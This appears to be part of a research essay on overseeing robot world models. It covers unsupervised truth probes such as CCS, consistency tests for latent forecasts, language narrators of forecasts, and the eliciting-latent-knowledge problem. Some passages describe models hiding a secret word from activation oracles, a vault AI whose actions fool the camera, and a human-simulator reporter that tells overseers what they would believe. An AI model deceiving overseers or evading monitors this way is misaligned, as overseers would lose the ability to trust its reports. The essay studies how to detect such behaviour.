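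Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on the right answers gave 83.7 percent. In another test, each real question came after a series of wrongly answered ones. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is the most encouraging result for oversight, because CCS stayed accurate when the model's answers got worse. But adding correctly answered questions instead affected the models in much the same way, so the added questions may have lowered accuracy only because they made the prompt unusual.

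The consistency loss may also matter less than the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two halves of each pair and found the direction in which these differences vary most. This method, principal component analysis (PCA), doesn't require the probabilities to be consistent, and it was right 70.1 percent of the time.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can satisfy the CCS loss. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, depending perhaps on whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, then

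loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

They also proved, using a slightly corrected loss, that for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the first.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One used the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "banana" to a random half of the prompts and "shed" to the others. CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of its probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Both prompts in a contrast pair contain the same added word, so a probe that detected only that word would give them the same probability and have a high loss. A probe with a low loss has to detect a combination, such as "banana" together with the answer "positive".

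A more realistic version added a character named Alice, who gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes learned her opinion. In another experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. Alice gave no opinion on that text, but the prompt showed her answering earlier questions wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. When the text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights.

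One reply is that proving bad probes exist doesn't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues agree, and say the result depends on which features happen to be prominent. Collin Burns has suggested that few features are consistent in the way truth is, so people could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) had already constructed several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many more, since predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. The same problem limits consistency penalties on reporters, since a human simulator can be perfectly consistent.

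We also don't know for certain what the probes in these experiments detected. A probe that seems to follow Alice's opinion may only check whether her word matches the answer at the end of the prompt, and in either case it doesn't detect the truth about the review.

### Unsupervised elicitation in 2025 and 2026

Later methods, known as unsupervised elicitation, use stronger consistency requirements to get accurate answers from a model without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization. Their algorithm starts with a few randomly labeled examples, then adds labels one at a time and revises earlier ones where needed. It searches for a set of labels D with a high score:

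U(D) = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the language model can predict each label from all the others, and α is a weight. The labels therefore have to follow a single concept that the model already represents. Counting contradictions helps prevent trivial solutions, such as labeling every answer true.

Training on these labels worked as well as training on the right answers for judging math solutions and common misconceptions. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model that used no human labels. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. But the algorithm did no better than guessing when the "better" poem in a pair was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's concept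 of a good poem matched that preference. The algorithm could fail in the same way if an overseer asks about a danger that the model doesn't represent as a distinct concept.

Simpler methods may work as well. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) compares the algorithm with several methods that need less compute. One of these repeatedly gives the model its own earlier answers as examples, and its labels were about as accurate as the algorithm's.

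In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods under less convenient conditions and found none that was reliable. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen math solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Many methods were also about as confident on questions of political values, which have no factual answer, as on mathematics.

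Another of their tests resembles the cup problem because the dangerous cases were rare. The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, the methods that learned from them ranked no more than 75 percent of pairs correctly. A probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 87 percent with a large model but only 67 percent with a small one. Combining many unsupervised probes helped in some tests but not reliably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalizing each cluster of similar activations separately so that distracting features stand out less. Canavan and colleagues also tried this, and it didn't change their conclusions.

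They warn that such failures may go unnoticed. These methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers, so an inadequate method may look fine until it fails badly.

### Consistency tests for latent forecasts

A latent forecast has no negation, so the pairs have to come from physics and geometry. Software testers use a similar approach, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output they don't know. They run a program P on two inputs x and y that satisfy a relation r₁, then check that the outputs P(x) and P(y) satisfy a corresponding relation r₂. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool for reinforcement learning, points out that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

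This approach has already reached forecasting and robotics. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) applied it to models that forecast where people will walk. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) tested five relations on five robot policies, and recommends combining them with ordinary checks of whether the robot completed its task. Five tests look promising for latent forecasts, though most of them are still proposals in that setting:

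| Test | Tried so far | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long jump against several short steps | On estimates of future reward; a proposal for latent forecasts | Errors that build up over a rollout | Errors common to both routes |
| Two camera views of one scene | On generated images; a proposal for latent forecasts | Errors that depend on the camera's position | Facts that neither camera records |
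| Mirrored scene and mirrored action | As a design principle; a proposal as a test | Differences between left and right | Wrong friction or gravity |
| Paired actions with opposite effects | In related training methods; a proposal as a test | Drift in forecasts of free movement | A model that ignores actions |
| Agreement between models | On latent forecasts, in safety filters | Gaps in the training data | Mistakes that all the models learned |

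### One long jump or several short steps

Suppose a predictor can forecast either one step or eight steps ahead. If Pₖ is the forecast k steps ahead, overseers can compare the two routes to the same moment:

gap = ‖ P₈(z, a₁…a₈) − P₁(… P₁(P₁(z, a₁), a₂) …, a₈) ‖

*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) describes a latent world model that can cover the same horizon in a few long jumps or many short ones. If one forecast puts the cup on the table and the other puts it on the floor, at least one of them is wrong. Overseers could calculate the gap between the two forecasts before the robot moves. As with prediction error, they would need to know how large the gap usually is.

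*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tried a related test. A reinforcement-learning agent can estimate its future reward from the present state, or predict several steps ahead and estimate the reward from there. The paper uses disagreement between these estimates as a sign that the agent is uncertain. But two very different forecasts can lead to the same reward estimate, so the test can miss a disagreement about where the cup will be.

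A small gap isn't strong evidence of accuracy. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026) compared forecasts two seconds ahead with real outcomes on 256 tasks. The latent error was 0.818 for a single jump, 0.868 for four steps and 0.994 for eight. Errors accumulated over the shorter steps, but the single jump already had 82 percent of the eight-step rollout's error.

The test is also less useful if the model is trained to make the two routes agree. *Escaping the One-Step Trap* (2026) proposes building long jumps by combining two jumps of half the length. This could make planning much faster, but a model that learned to make the routes agree could pass the test even when both are wrong.

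Some papers also use "consistency" for comparisons with real outcomes. *From Word to World* (2025) measures how well model-generated trajectories still work in the actual environment, and reports figures of 91 to 96 percent in three structured text environments but usually below 80 percent on a simulated shopping site. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) proposes "latent rollout consistency", which compares a rollout with encodings of later observations. Both measures are valuable, but like prediction error, they are available only once the real outcomes have been observed.

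### Two cameras and a mirror

Forecasts made from two cameras filming the same cup on a table should be compatible. Their latent states don't have to match, so overseers would train a probe for each camera to read the cup's predicted position in centimeters from the table's edge, then compare the two readings. Training the probes requires labeled positions, but the comparison doesn't require knowing where the cup ends up.

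Comparing forecasts from two cameras at different angles could detect V-JEPA 2-AC's sensitivity to camera position, because that sensitivity should make the forecasts disagree about where the gripper will go.

*ConsistWorld* (2026) measured agreement between views in a model that generates images for several agents in one scene. The model's visual-difference score rose only from 0.108 to 0.134 when the videos doubled in length. Without the components that retrieve and select earlier views, the score was 0.394 for the shorter videos and 0.468 for the longer ones. But consistent images can still show a false event. If the predictor has learned that cups always stay where the arm leaves them, it will forecast a standing cup from both camera views.

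A mirror test needs only one camera. Overseers flip the frame left to right and mirror the action. For V-JEPA 2-AC's seven-number actions, if the camera faces the robot squarely, this means reversing the sideways movement and two of the three rotations. A probe should then place the cup at the mirror image of its original forecast position.

This test might have revealed the problem with Nakamura and colleagues' car model, which was trained without any right turns. The model forecast left turns well, but a mirrored left turn is a right turn, so the two forecasts would probably not have matched. On a real robot, however, false alarms are likely. A flipped frame may show cables on the wrong side of the arm and labels written backward, so a model might fail on it and still forecast real movements to the right well.

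*Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) builds symmetries into the latent space, so that rotating an object, for example, corresponds to a known operation on the latent state. This would let overseers compare latent states without a probe. But a model with a built-in symmetry passes the corresponding test by design, whether or not its other forecasts are accurate.

### Opposite actions and "what if" questions

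If the gripper moves 5 centimeters to the right through empty air and then 5 centimeters back, it should end where it started. For an action a and its reverse −a, the forecast should satisfy

P(P(z, a), −a) ≈ z

This test doesn't require a recorded outcome, unlike measuring how prediction error responds to a reversed action. But a predictor that ignores actions and always forecasts no change will pass perfectly, so overseers must also check that the forecast changes after the first move.

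*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) calls a related failure "counterfactual collapse". Its training method keeps the imagined futures for different actions distinct whenever their outcomes differ. This is a useful goal, but it requires first establishing that the outcomes differ.

The return test also stops working when the gripper touches something. If the gripper pushes a cup to the right and then moves back, the cup should stay in its new place. If the push knocks the cup off the table, no reverse movement will put it back. Test writers need to know which parts of the scene should return to their starting positions.

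Comparing actions requires keeping the rest of the situation the same. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this the same-world constraint and applies it to hidden conditions as well as visible ones. If a model's forecast for one action starts with a full cup and its forecast for another starts with an empty cup, the difference between the forecasts isn't due to the action alone.

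Hidden conditions also limit what a model can learn from ordinary recordings. Zidan and colleagues point out that several latent models may fit the same recordings perfectly and still differ on what would have happened under other actions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened can't, by itself, determine what a different action would have led to under the same hidden disturbance, no matter how large it is or how much data it is trained on.

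The paper offers a remedy for the time after the robot has acted. Let z′ be the encoding of the real outcome, a the action the robot took and b the alternative:

counterfactual ≈ z′ + P(z, b) − P(z, a)

A model forecasts that one command will move a boat 10 meters east and that a second will move it 10 meters north. An unseen current also moves the boat, so when it follows the first command, it ends up 10 meters east and 2 meters south. The second forecast differs from the first by 10 meters north and 10 meters west. Adding that difference to the observed outcome gives an estimate of 8 meters north for the second command. The observed outcome includes the effect of the current, which the model had no way to predict.

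On four simulators, this correction raised the R² for counterfactual outcomes from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent with the same world models. It can fail at sudden changes, such as a collision, or when the disturbance changes the strength of the command. It also can't show whether an action is safe before the robot tries anything.

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) tests "what if" forecasts by changing one property of an object and checking whether the model can pick out the correct next state. This is a stronger test than checking internal consistency, but it requires knowing the correct counterfactual outcome, which is hard to get outside a simulator.

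### When two models agree

Seo and colleagues' safety filter already uses disagreement between predictors to detect unfamiliar situations. Its predictors share an encoder, so their latent forecasts are directly comparable. Overseers would again have to compare probe readings if the models had different encoders.

Agreement is useful only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this for pairs of language models. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

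p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the cup example, suppose one model misses 10 percent of falls and the other misses 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both models miss 0.5 percent of falls. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for one type of probe, both miss 2.3 percent, nearly five times as many.

They tested 15 models from five families. With that probe, choosing two models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

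They also found a way to prove some shared errors without labels, by giving each model pairs of opposite claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers look just like correct ones. CCS has the same ambiguity, because the right answers and their exact opposites have the same loss.

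When the researchers adjusted for a bias toward answering yes, contradictions revealed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' answers. They revealed fewer when a probe was trained on both claims in each pair, because its answers rarely contradict each other even when they are wrong.

A consistency test for latent forecasts could use one probe for "the cup will be on the table" and another for "the cup will be on the floor". If both probes return yes, the forecast or a probe is wrong. But if the predictor has wrongly learned that cups never fall, only the first probe will return yes, and the test will miss the error. A second predictor trained on the same videos may make the same error, so comparing the two may not reveal it either.

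### A consistent model with the wrong gravity

Imagine a world model that is perfectly coherent but uses the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 meters per second squared instead of 9.8. A cup slides off a table 75 centimeters high. In the model, it falls 5 centimeters in the first quarter of a second and 15 in the next, for a total of 20. A single half-second jump gives the same answer:

½ × 1.6 × 0.5² = 0.20 meters

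The model passes every internal test, but its forecast is wrong. It predicts that the cup will hit the floor in 0.97 seconds, when a real cup would take 0.39. The long and short routes still agree exactly, and two cameras and a mirror all show the same slow fall. Moving the gripper out and back returns it to its starting point, and a second model with the same gravity agrees with the first. A planner using this forecast might count on catching the cup when there is no time to do so.

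The tests fail because all the forecasts would be true if the robot were on the surface of the Moon, so they can't contradict one another. No test that uses only relations between forecasts can determine whether the robot is actually there.

A test of real video generators illustrates both the value and the limit of internal relations. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, had models generate two balls falling from different heights, h₁ and h₂. If both start from rest at the same moment, their fall times should satisfy

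t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂

A ball dropped from four times the height takes twice as long to land. This ratio doesn't depend on the strength of gravity, so a generator that consistently simulated the Moon's gravity would pass a test of it. Most of the generators failed, so the test revealed a fault even though it didn't use the scale of the scene or the speed of the video. The researchers needed known heights and a clock to find that the balls also fell too slowly, with effective gravities of 0.38 to 2.27 meters per second squared. Training one generator further on 100 correct clips raised its average from 1.81 to 6.43.

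Those clips are a source of information about the world that doesn't come from the model. Unsupervised elicitation also relies on such a source. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which coherence works because the language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text, and it describes the whole process as semi-supervised. Latent world models learn from real video too, but they may not have learned the facts an overseer needs.

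Consistency tests can extend the evidence from a few measurements to other forecasts. A film showing that a cup falls 31 centimeters in the first quarter of a second would rule out the Moon model. If another model matches that measurement and its short and long forecasts agree with each other, we have some reason to trust its forecasts of longer falls that nobody has filmed. But the measurement supports only the forecasts that a tested relation connects to it, so timing a falling cup provides no evidence about whether somebody latched the table's folding leaf.

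## Can a latent forecast be put into words?

Someone supervising the robot at the table may want to ask whether the folding leaf will hold. A picture of the table doesn't show this, and a probe can predict it only if somebody trained one for that question. A narrator, meaning a language model that takes the latent forecast as input, could answer in a sentence. It could also describe facts that no camera would show, such as whether a closed box is full. Software could then search thousands of narrated plans for the word "spill".

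Words also leave a lot out. "The robot grasps the cup by the handle" omits how close the cup is to the edge, which even a poor picture might show. A sentence can also hide uncertainty that a decoded image would show as blur. When a latent state leaves open whether a cup is present, a squared-error decoder draws a faint one, while a language model tends to produce a fluent sentence about a single outcome.

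### Narrating a robot's options

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes FOREWARN, the most direct test of whether a latent forecast can be put into words. FOREWARN works with a robot policy that has learned several ways to do a task but often picks an unsuitable one.

1. The policy proposes 100 plans, and the software groups them into six.
2. A DreamerV3 world model computes a rollout of 64 latent states for each of the six, which covers about four seconds. The software keeps every fourth state.
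3. A linear layer converts each of the 16 remaining states into a vector that Llama 3.2, a language model with 11 billion parameters, can process like a word.
4. Llama writes a one-sentence narration of each outcome.
5. Llama then receives the six narrations with the user's instructions and chooses a plan.

A real Franka arm had to pick up a cup, pick up a bag of chips, or put a fork in a bowl. For each task, Wu and colleagues had 350 recordings, including failures, and used 300 for training and 50 for testing. They wrote the narrations by hand from the recorded frames, noting details such as which part of the cup the gripper held. They then froze the world model and trained the linear layer and a small set of adjustments to Llama.

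The researchers also judged whether each new narration matched what had happened:

| Narrator | Input | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama | Latent forecasts | 87% | 75% |
| Trained Llama | Encodings of the real outcome | 92% | 77% |
| Trained Llama | Present frame and planned actions | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Pictures decoded from the forecasts | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | Real frames of the outcome | 61% | 43% |

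Narrations based on latent forecasts were right 82 percent of the time on average, compared with 35 percent for those based on decoded pictures. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o, which narrated the pictures, had no training on these narrations and was right only 52 percent of the time even with real frames. A fair test of whether latent states are better than pictures would train the same model on decoded pictures. The third row is a better comparison, because that version of Llama learned from the same narrations without a world model. That version did far worse, so the forecasts evidently supplied most of the useful information.

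The narrations also covered a small range of events. In the cup task they fell into three groups: a grasp by the handle, a grasp by the rim, and a failed grasp. If these were equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time, and a narrator could do well by choosing among three stock sentences. DreamerV3 is also a favorable case because it trains with a decoder. Nobody has shown that the same linear layer would work on V-JEPA 2-AC.

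### Changing the instructions

The gains in task success were large. Wu and colleagues compared FOREWARN with the policy alone and with a classifier they trained to predict success from the same latent forecasts. They then changed the instructions. In the cup task, the original request was to serve a guest water, which made the handle the right place to grip. The new instructions warned that the handle was covered with oil.

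| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instructions | Bag, new instructions | Fork, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

According to the paper, each figure comes from 20 trials, though its error margins are consistent with ten. With either number, the drop from 80 percent to zero is too large to be chance. The classifier had learned that gripping the handle means success and couldn't account for the oil. FOREWARN's narrations included the grip, so Llama could infer from the new instructions that the rim was better. Writing the narration seems to matter, because a version of Llama trained to pick plans straight from the latent states fell to between 30 and 40 percent under the new instructions.

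I think this is the best argument for words in oversight.

 

A safety filter or a probe has its standard built in, so changing the rule requires new labels and retraining. With narrations, a person can change the rule by writing a sentence.

Wu and colleagues paired each latent forecast with a narration of what happened, so Llama can learn to correct the predictor's errors, as a decoder trained on rollouts can. These corrections would hide the errors from anyone auditing the predictor. Here too, a second narrator trained only on encodings of real frames would help expose the corrections.

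FOREWARN also narrates only the most likely rollout for each plan, so the narrator may receive no sign of an unlikely fall.

### When the robot should ask

FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans, even when all of them are bad or the instructions fit several. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a "none of the above" option and uses conformal calibration to decide which options remain plausible.

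A language model assigns each option a probability. For calibration, people mark the correct options at every decision in a set of complete task runs, and each run gets the score

score = 1 − min P(correct option)

where the minimum covers every decision in the run and every correct option. Yuan and colleagues score whole runs because each decision affects the next, so single decisions aren't independent. The scores determine a cutoff that should keep the correct options in play in at least a chosen share of new runs.

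Suppose the cutoff is a probability of 0.2 and the robot has to put a block in a hole:

| Left hole | Right hole | None of the above | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Acts |
| 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | Asks which hole the user meant |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 | Requests a human correction and learns from it |

Yuan and colleagues report a 30 percent improvement over uncalibrated steering when the instructions were ambiguous. The last row may matter more to an overseer, since it lets the robot reject every plan.

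The guarantee covers the choice among narrations but does not ensure that they are true. In this system, Gemini writes the narrations from decoded pictures, so if the decoder draws a standing cup in place of a falling one, the narration will be wrong too. If the people who label the calibration runs rely on the same narrations, they will mark the wrong plan as correct, and the statistics will not show the error.

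### Forecasting the sentence itself

Another approach makes the forecast a piece of language from the start. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) combines video encodings from a frozen V-JEPA 2 with a written question. A predictor outputs 1,536 numbers, which training pulls toward the encoding of the correct answer and away from the encodings of other answers. A separate decoder can turn the numbers into text.

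Chen and colleagues ask, as an example, what will happen if someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" share no words, but a good text encoder places them close together, so the predictor doesn't have to produce a particular wording. During a long video, the software tracks the predicted encodings and decodes them only when they change a lot. This cut the number of decodings by a factor of about 2.85 with similar caption quality.

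Overseers could even do without the decoder by encoding the sentences "the cup stays on the table" and "the cup falls off the table" and measuring which is closer to the forecast. Chen and colleagues classify videos this way. But an encoder that ignores differences in wording may also place "near the edge" close to "over the edge". And if a cup slides two centimeters, the encoding may not change enough to trigger a new sentence.

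VL-JEPA takes video and text as input, but not a robot's planned movements, so it can't yet put a planner's forecasts into words. Its results also depend heavily on labeled examples. On SSv2, a set of clips of people handling objects, it named the right action 19.3 percent of the time before training on such labels and 73.2 percent afterward.

### Matching images and text by a rotation

Labeled examples are scarce for robots, and especially for accidents. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, offered a possible way to need fewer of them. They proved that, under idealized conditions, an image encoder and a text encoder trained separately will learn the same latent space up to a rotation:

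E_text(description) = Q · E_image(photograph)

Here the description and the photograph are of the same scene, and Q is the same rotation (possibly with a reflection) for every scene. Q preserves distances, so two scenes that are close in one space are equally close in the other.

In the proof, each encoder learns by matching pairs of observations, and its loss depends only on which scenes the pairs connect and how the encodings are distributed. If photographs and descriptions connect the same scenes, both encoders solve the same problem in different coordinates. The theorem assumes that this problem has only one solution apart from rotations. It also requires each pair to be two separate observations of a scene, such as two people's descriptions of it. If the pair is two crops of one photograph, an encoder may use part of its latent space for lighting or viewpoint, which no description can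 match.

Balestriero and LeCun used the result to build a captioner. They trained a language model on text alone to reconstruct captions from their encodings, after adding noise to the encodings. To caption a photograph, they encoded it, applied the rotation and ran the language model on the rotated encoding. The best version scored 0.838 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, compared with about 0.92 for captioners built on encoders trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

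None of the captioner's networks was trained on image-caption pairs, but the researchers fitted the rotation on 30,000 such pairs. They can also estimate a rotation without any pairs, from the shapes of the two latent spaces, but captioning this way has worked poorly so far. On another set of photographs, it scored 0.158, compared with 0.430 for a rotation fitted on pairs and 0.028 for a random map.

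*From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also describes pair-free matching as fragile with one image encoder and one text encoder. Using several of each made it more reliable, and comparing separately fitted maps revealed failures. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports only a weak rotation relation between two independently trained satellite-image encoders. Those encoders learned from crops, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but most existing image encoders learn from crops too.

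Besides needing fewer labels, a rotation is attractive for oversight because it can do little computation of its own. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the rotation with a small neural network, captions got slightly worse on photographs like those used for fitting and much worse on a different collection, where the score fell from 0.802 to 0.585. A narrator with a fixed rotation would also be less able to correct a predictor's mistakes than one trained on the outcomes of forecasts.

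But the captioner describes photographs that already exist. The proof explicitly excludes world models with a learned predictor, which include every action-conditioned model in the robot experiments. Even if the rotation works for encodings of real frames, a latent forecast may lie where no real frame is encoded. Researchers could test this with little effort by fitting the rotation on ordinary robot footage, captioning both the forecasts and the encodings of the frames that followed, and counting how often the two captions disagree about the cup.

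### Good answers from very little information

A follow-up in November moved from photographs to physical simulations. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Platonic Reasoning*, encoded simulations of fluids and gases with a frozen model and fitted a linear map to text on only ten labeled examples. (They used a few hundred more to choose settings.) For each simulation, the map retrieved the five closest descriptions from a library, and a language model used them to answer questions. In another version, a decoder trained only on text answered directly. Two language models graded the answers out of 100:

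| What answered the questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model trained on the same ten examples, with images of the simulation | 51.3 |
| Text-trained decoder with no input | 51.9 |
| Text-trained decoder with the mapped encoding | 61.0 |
| Language model with five random descriptions | 36.4 |
| Language model with the five retrieved descriptions | 66.2 |

The decoder in the second row received no information about the simulation but still got more than half marks, because many questions have an answer that is usually right. This is a reason to worry about judging a narrator by how sensible it sounds.

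Most of the improvement came from identifying which physical system the simulation showed. When Balestriero and LeCun gave the language model random descriptions of the correct system, it scored about as well as with the retrieved ones, at least where the map had identified the system. The map conveyed very little about a simulation's starting conditions. But on questions about how a single run developed, the retrieved descriptions helped somewhat beyond identifying the system.

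A robot narrator could also be right on most trials without using the forecast. It might recognize that an arm is setting down a cup and report that the cup will stand, since cups usually do. It would then miss the falls, which are what overseers need it to catch. Overseers should therefore always run the narrator with no forecast, and with a forecast from another trial, and count how many falls it catches in each case.

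*Platonic Reasoning* also contains a theorem about what text can convey. Let g be the latent state of a scene and t a description of it. The part of the latent state that descriptions can predict is

b(t) = E[g | t]

and no text encoder can align with the rest, however many labeled examples it has. Suppose one number in the latent state is +1 when the robot's grip is firm and −1 when it is loose. If the two are equally common and the descriptions never mention grip, then the average of that number is zero for every description, so nothing in the text corresponds to it. Descriptions that mention grip would solve the problem, but somebody would have to measure the grip in order to write them.

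### Can a narrator report what its labelers couldn't see?

Every narrator so far was trained on sentences that people, or models trained on people's writing, could produce. Wu and colleagues wrote their training sentences from camera frames. Wherever the footage shows everything that matters, a direct translator would score the same as a human simulator, which reports only what a viewer would believe. The new instructions in the FOREWARN tests don't distinguish the two, because they changed which grip was desirable, and the grip was always visible.

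Work on language models gives some reason for hope. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, using about a million examples with known answers, such as the text that came just before. They then tested these oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracles had never received activations from such models, and the word didn't appear in the text, but they named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that also examined the model's internals. Training on checkable answers can therefore carry over to concealed ones, though not reliably. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that stopped detecting particular concepts after further training on activations from models that were hiding a word. *Confidence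 and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines when to trust an oracle's confidence. It also adds an oracle for a model with 27 billion parameters, which took about 36 hours to train on one graphics card. Language models may be the easier case, since their activations come from processing text, while a robot's latent states come from cameras and sensors.

An experiment with bottles could test the same kind of transfer in a robot. The world model, like the one Kim and colleagues used for pouring rice, would receive touch readings as well as images. Researchers would train the narrator on transparent bottles, where labelers can see whether there is rice inside, and then ask it whether opaque bottles contain rice. They would weigh the opaque bottles to get the answers, but would keep those answers out of the narrator's training.

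Experimenters should first train a probe to predict the true contents of some opaque bottles from the latent forecasts. If the probe fails, the forecasts may not contain that information, in which case the narrator couldn't report it. If the probe succeeds but the narrator answers no better than someone looking at the outside of the bottle, its training has taught it to describe appearances. The opaque bottles should also match the transparent ones in shape and weight, so that the narrator can't use a difference between them as a shortcut.

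A narrator that passed would have correctly extended its use of a word from cases people could see to cases they couldn't. This would be encouraging evidence that the narrator could also describe other facts that affect the sensors in the same way whether or not people can see them. It would be much weaker evidence that the narrator could describe the latch on the folding leaf, which may never have affected the touch readings.

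## How can a model be made to report what people cannot see?

The bottle experiment would test whether a narrator can describe contents that its labelers couldn't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats this as a general problem. A model may have information that would change people's decisions but doesn't appear in its ordinary output, and overseers want to train it to report that information even where they can't check the answers. The report came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and its title, often shortened to ELK, became the name of the problem.

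### The vault and the reporter

The report's main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which contains a diamond, a camera, and many locks and traps that an AI system operates. The system's predictor takes recent video and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record. A search tries many series of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video is rated highest.

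Some actions make the video look good without protecting the diamond, such as swapping it for a fake or making the camera replay an old recording. But to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond while a robber carries the real one away, the predictor probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?"

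People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, such as recordings in which a weak AI system operates the vault. A direct translator and a human simulator do equally well on these cases:

| Use of the case | What happens | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
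| Training | A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training | A robber takes it after taping a photograph over the lens | Photograph with a visible edge | No | No | No |
| Operation | A robber takes it while the camera replays a perfect recording | Diamond in place | None | No | Yes |

When the training labels are all correct, both reporters match them, so the labels do not favor the direct translator over the human simulator. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If the labelers mistake a glass copy for the diamond, the human simulator reproduces their mistake, while training penalizes the direct translator for its correct answer.

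### When the predictor outputs no video

The vault's predictor at least gives people a video. Write z for the predictor's internal state and v for its predicted video. The direct translator computes T(z), where T translates the state into human concepts, and the human simulator computes B(v), where B is what a viewer would believe. A predictor like V-JEPA 2-AC outputs no v, so a human simulator has to compute

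answer = B(D(z))

where D is a learned translation from the latent forecast to what the camera would show. D may be buried inside the reporter and never produce an actual picture.

A latent forecast makes the problem worse in two ways. In the vault, people can watch the predicted video and catch wrong answers about anything visible. With a latent forecast, a human simulator can be wrong even about a cup in plain view, because D can fail like any other decoder. People also lose a source of labels. They can judge a predicted video of a plan that the vault never carries out, but they can label a latent forecast only after the robot acts and the camera records the result. The training data will therefore contain few of the dangerous plans that matter most.

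The human simulator now has to learn D as well as B, which could make the direct translator easier to learn by comparison. The advantage may be small, though, because the reporter needs only the parts of D that determine the viewer's belief. A reporter built from a language model, as in FOREWARN, also starts with much of B already learned.

If two real states produce the same latent forecast, no reporter can recover a fact that distinguishes them. The proposals below therefore assume that the latent forecast contains the answer.

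### Labels from people who know more

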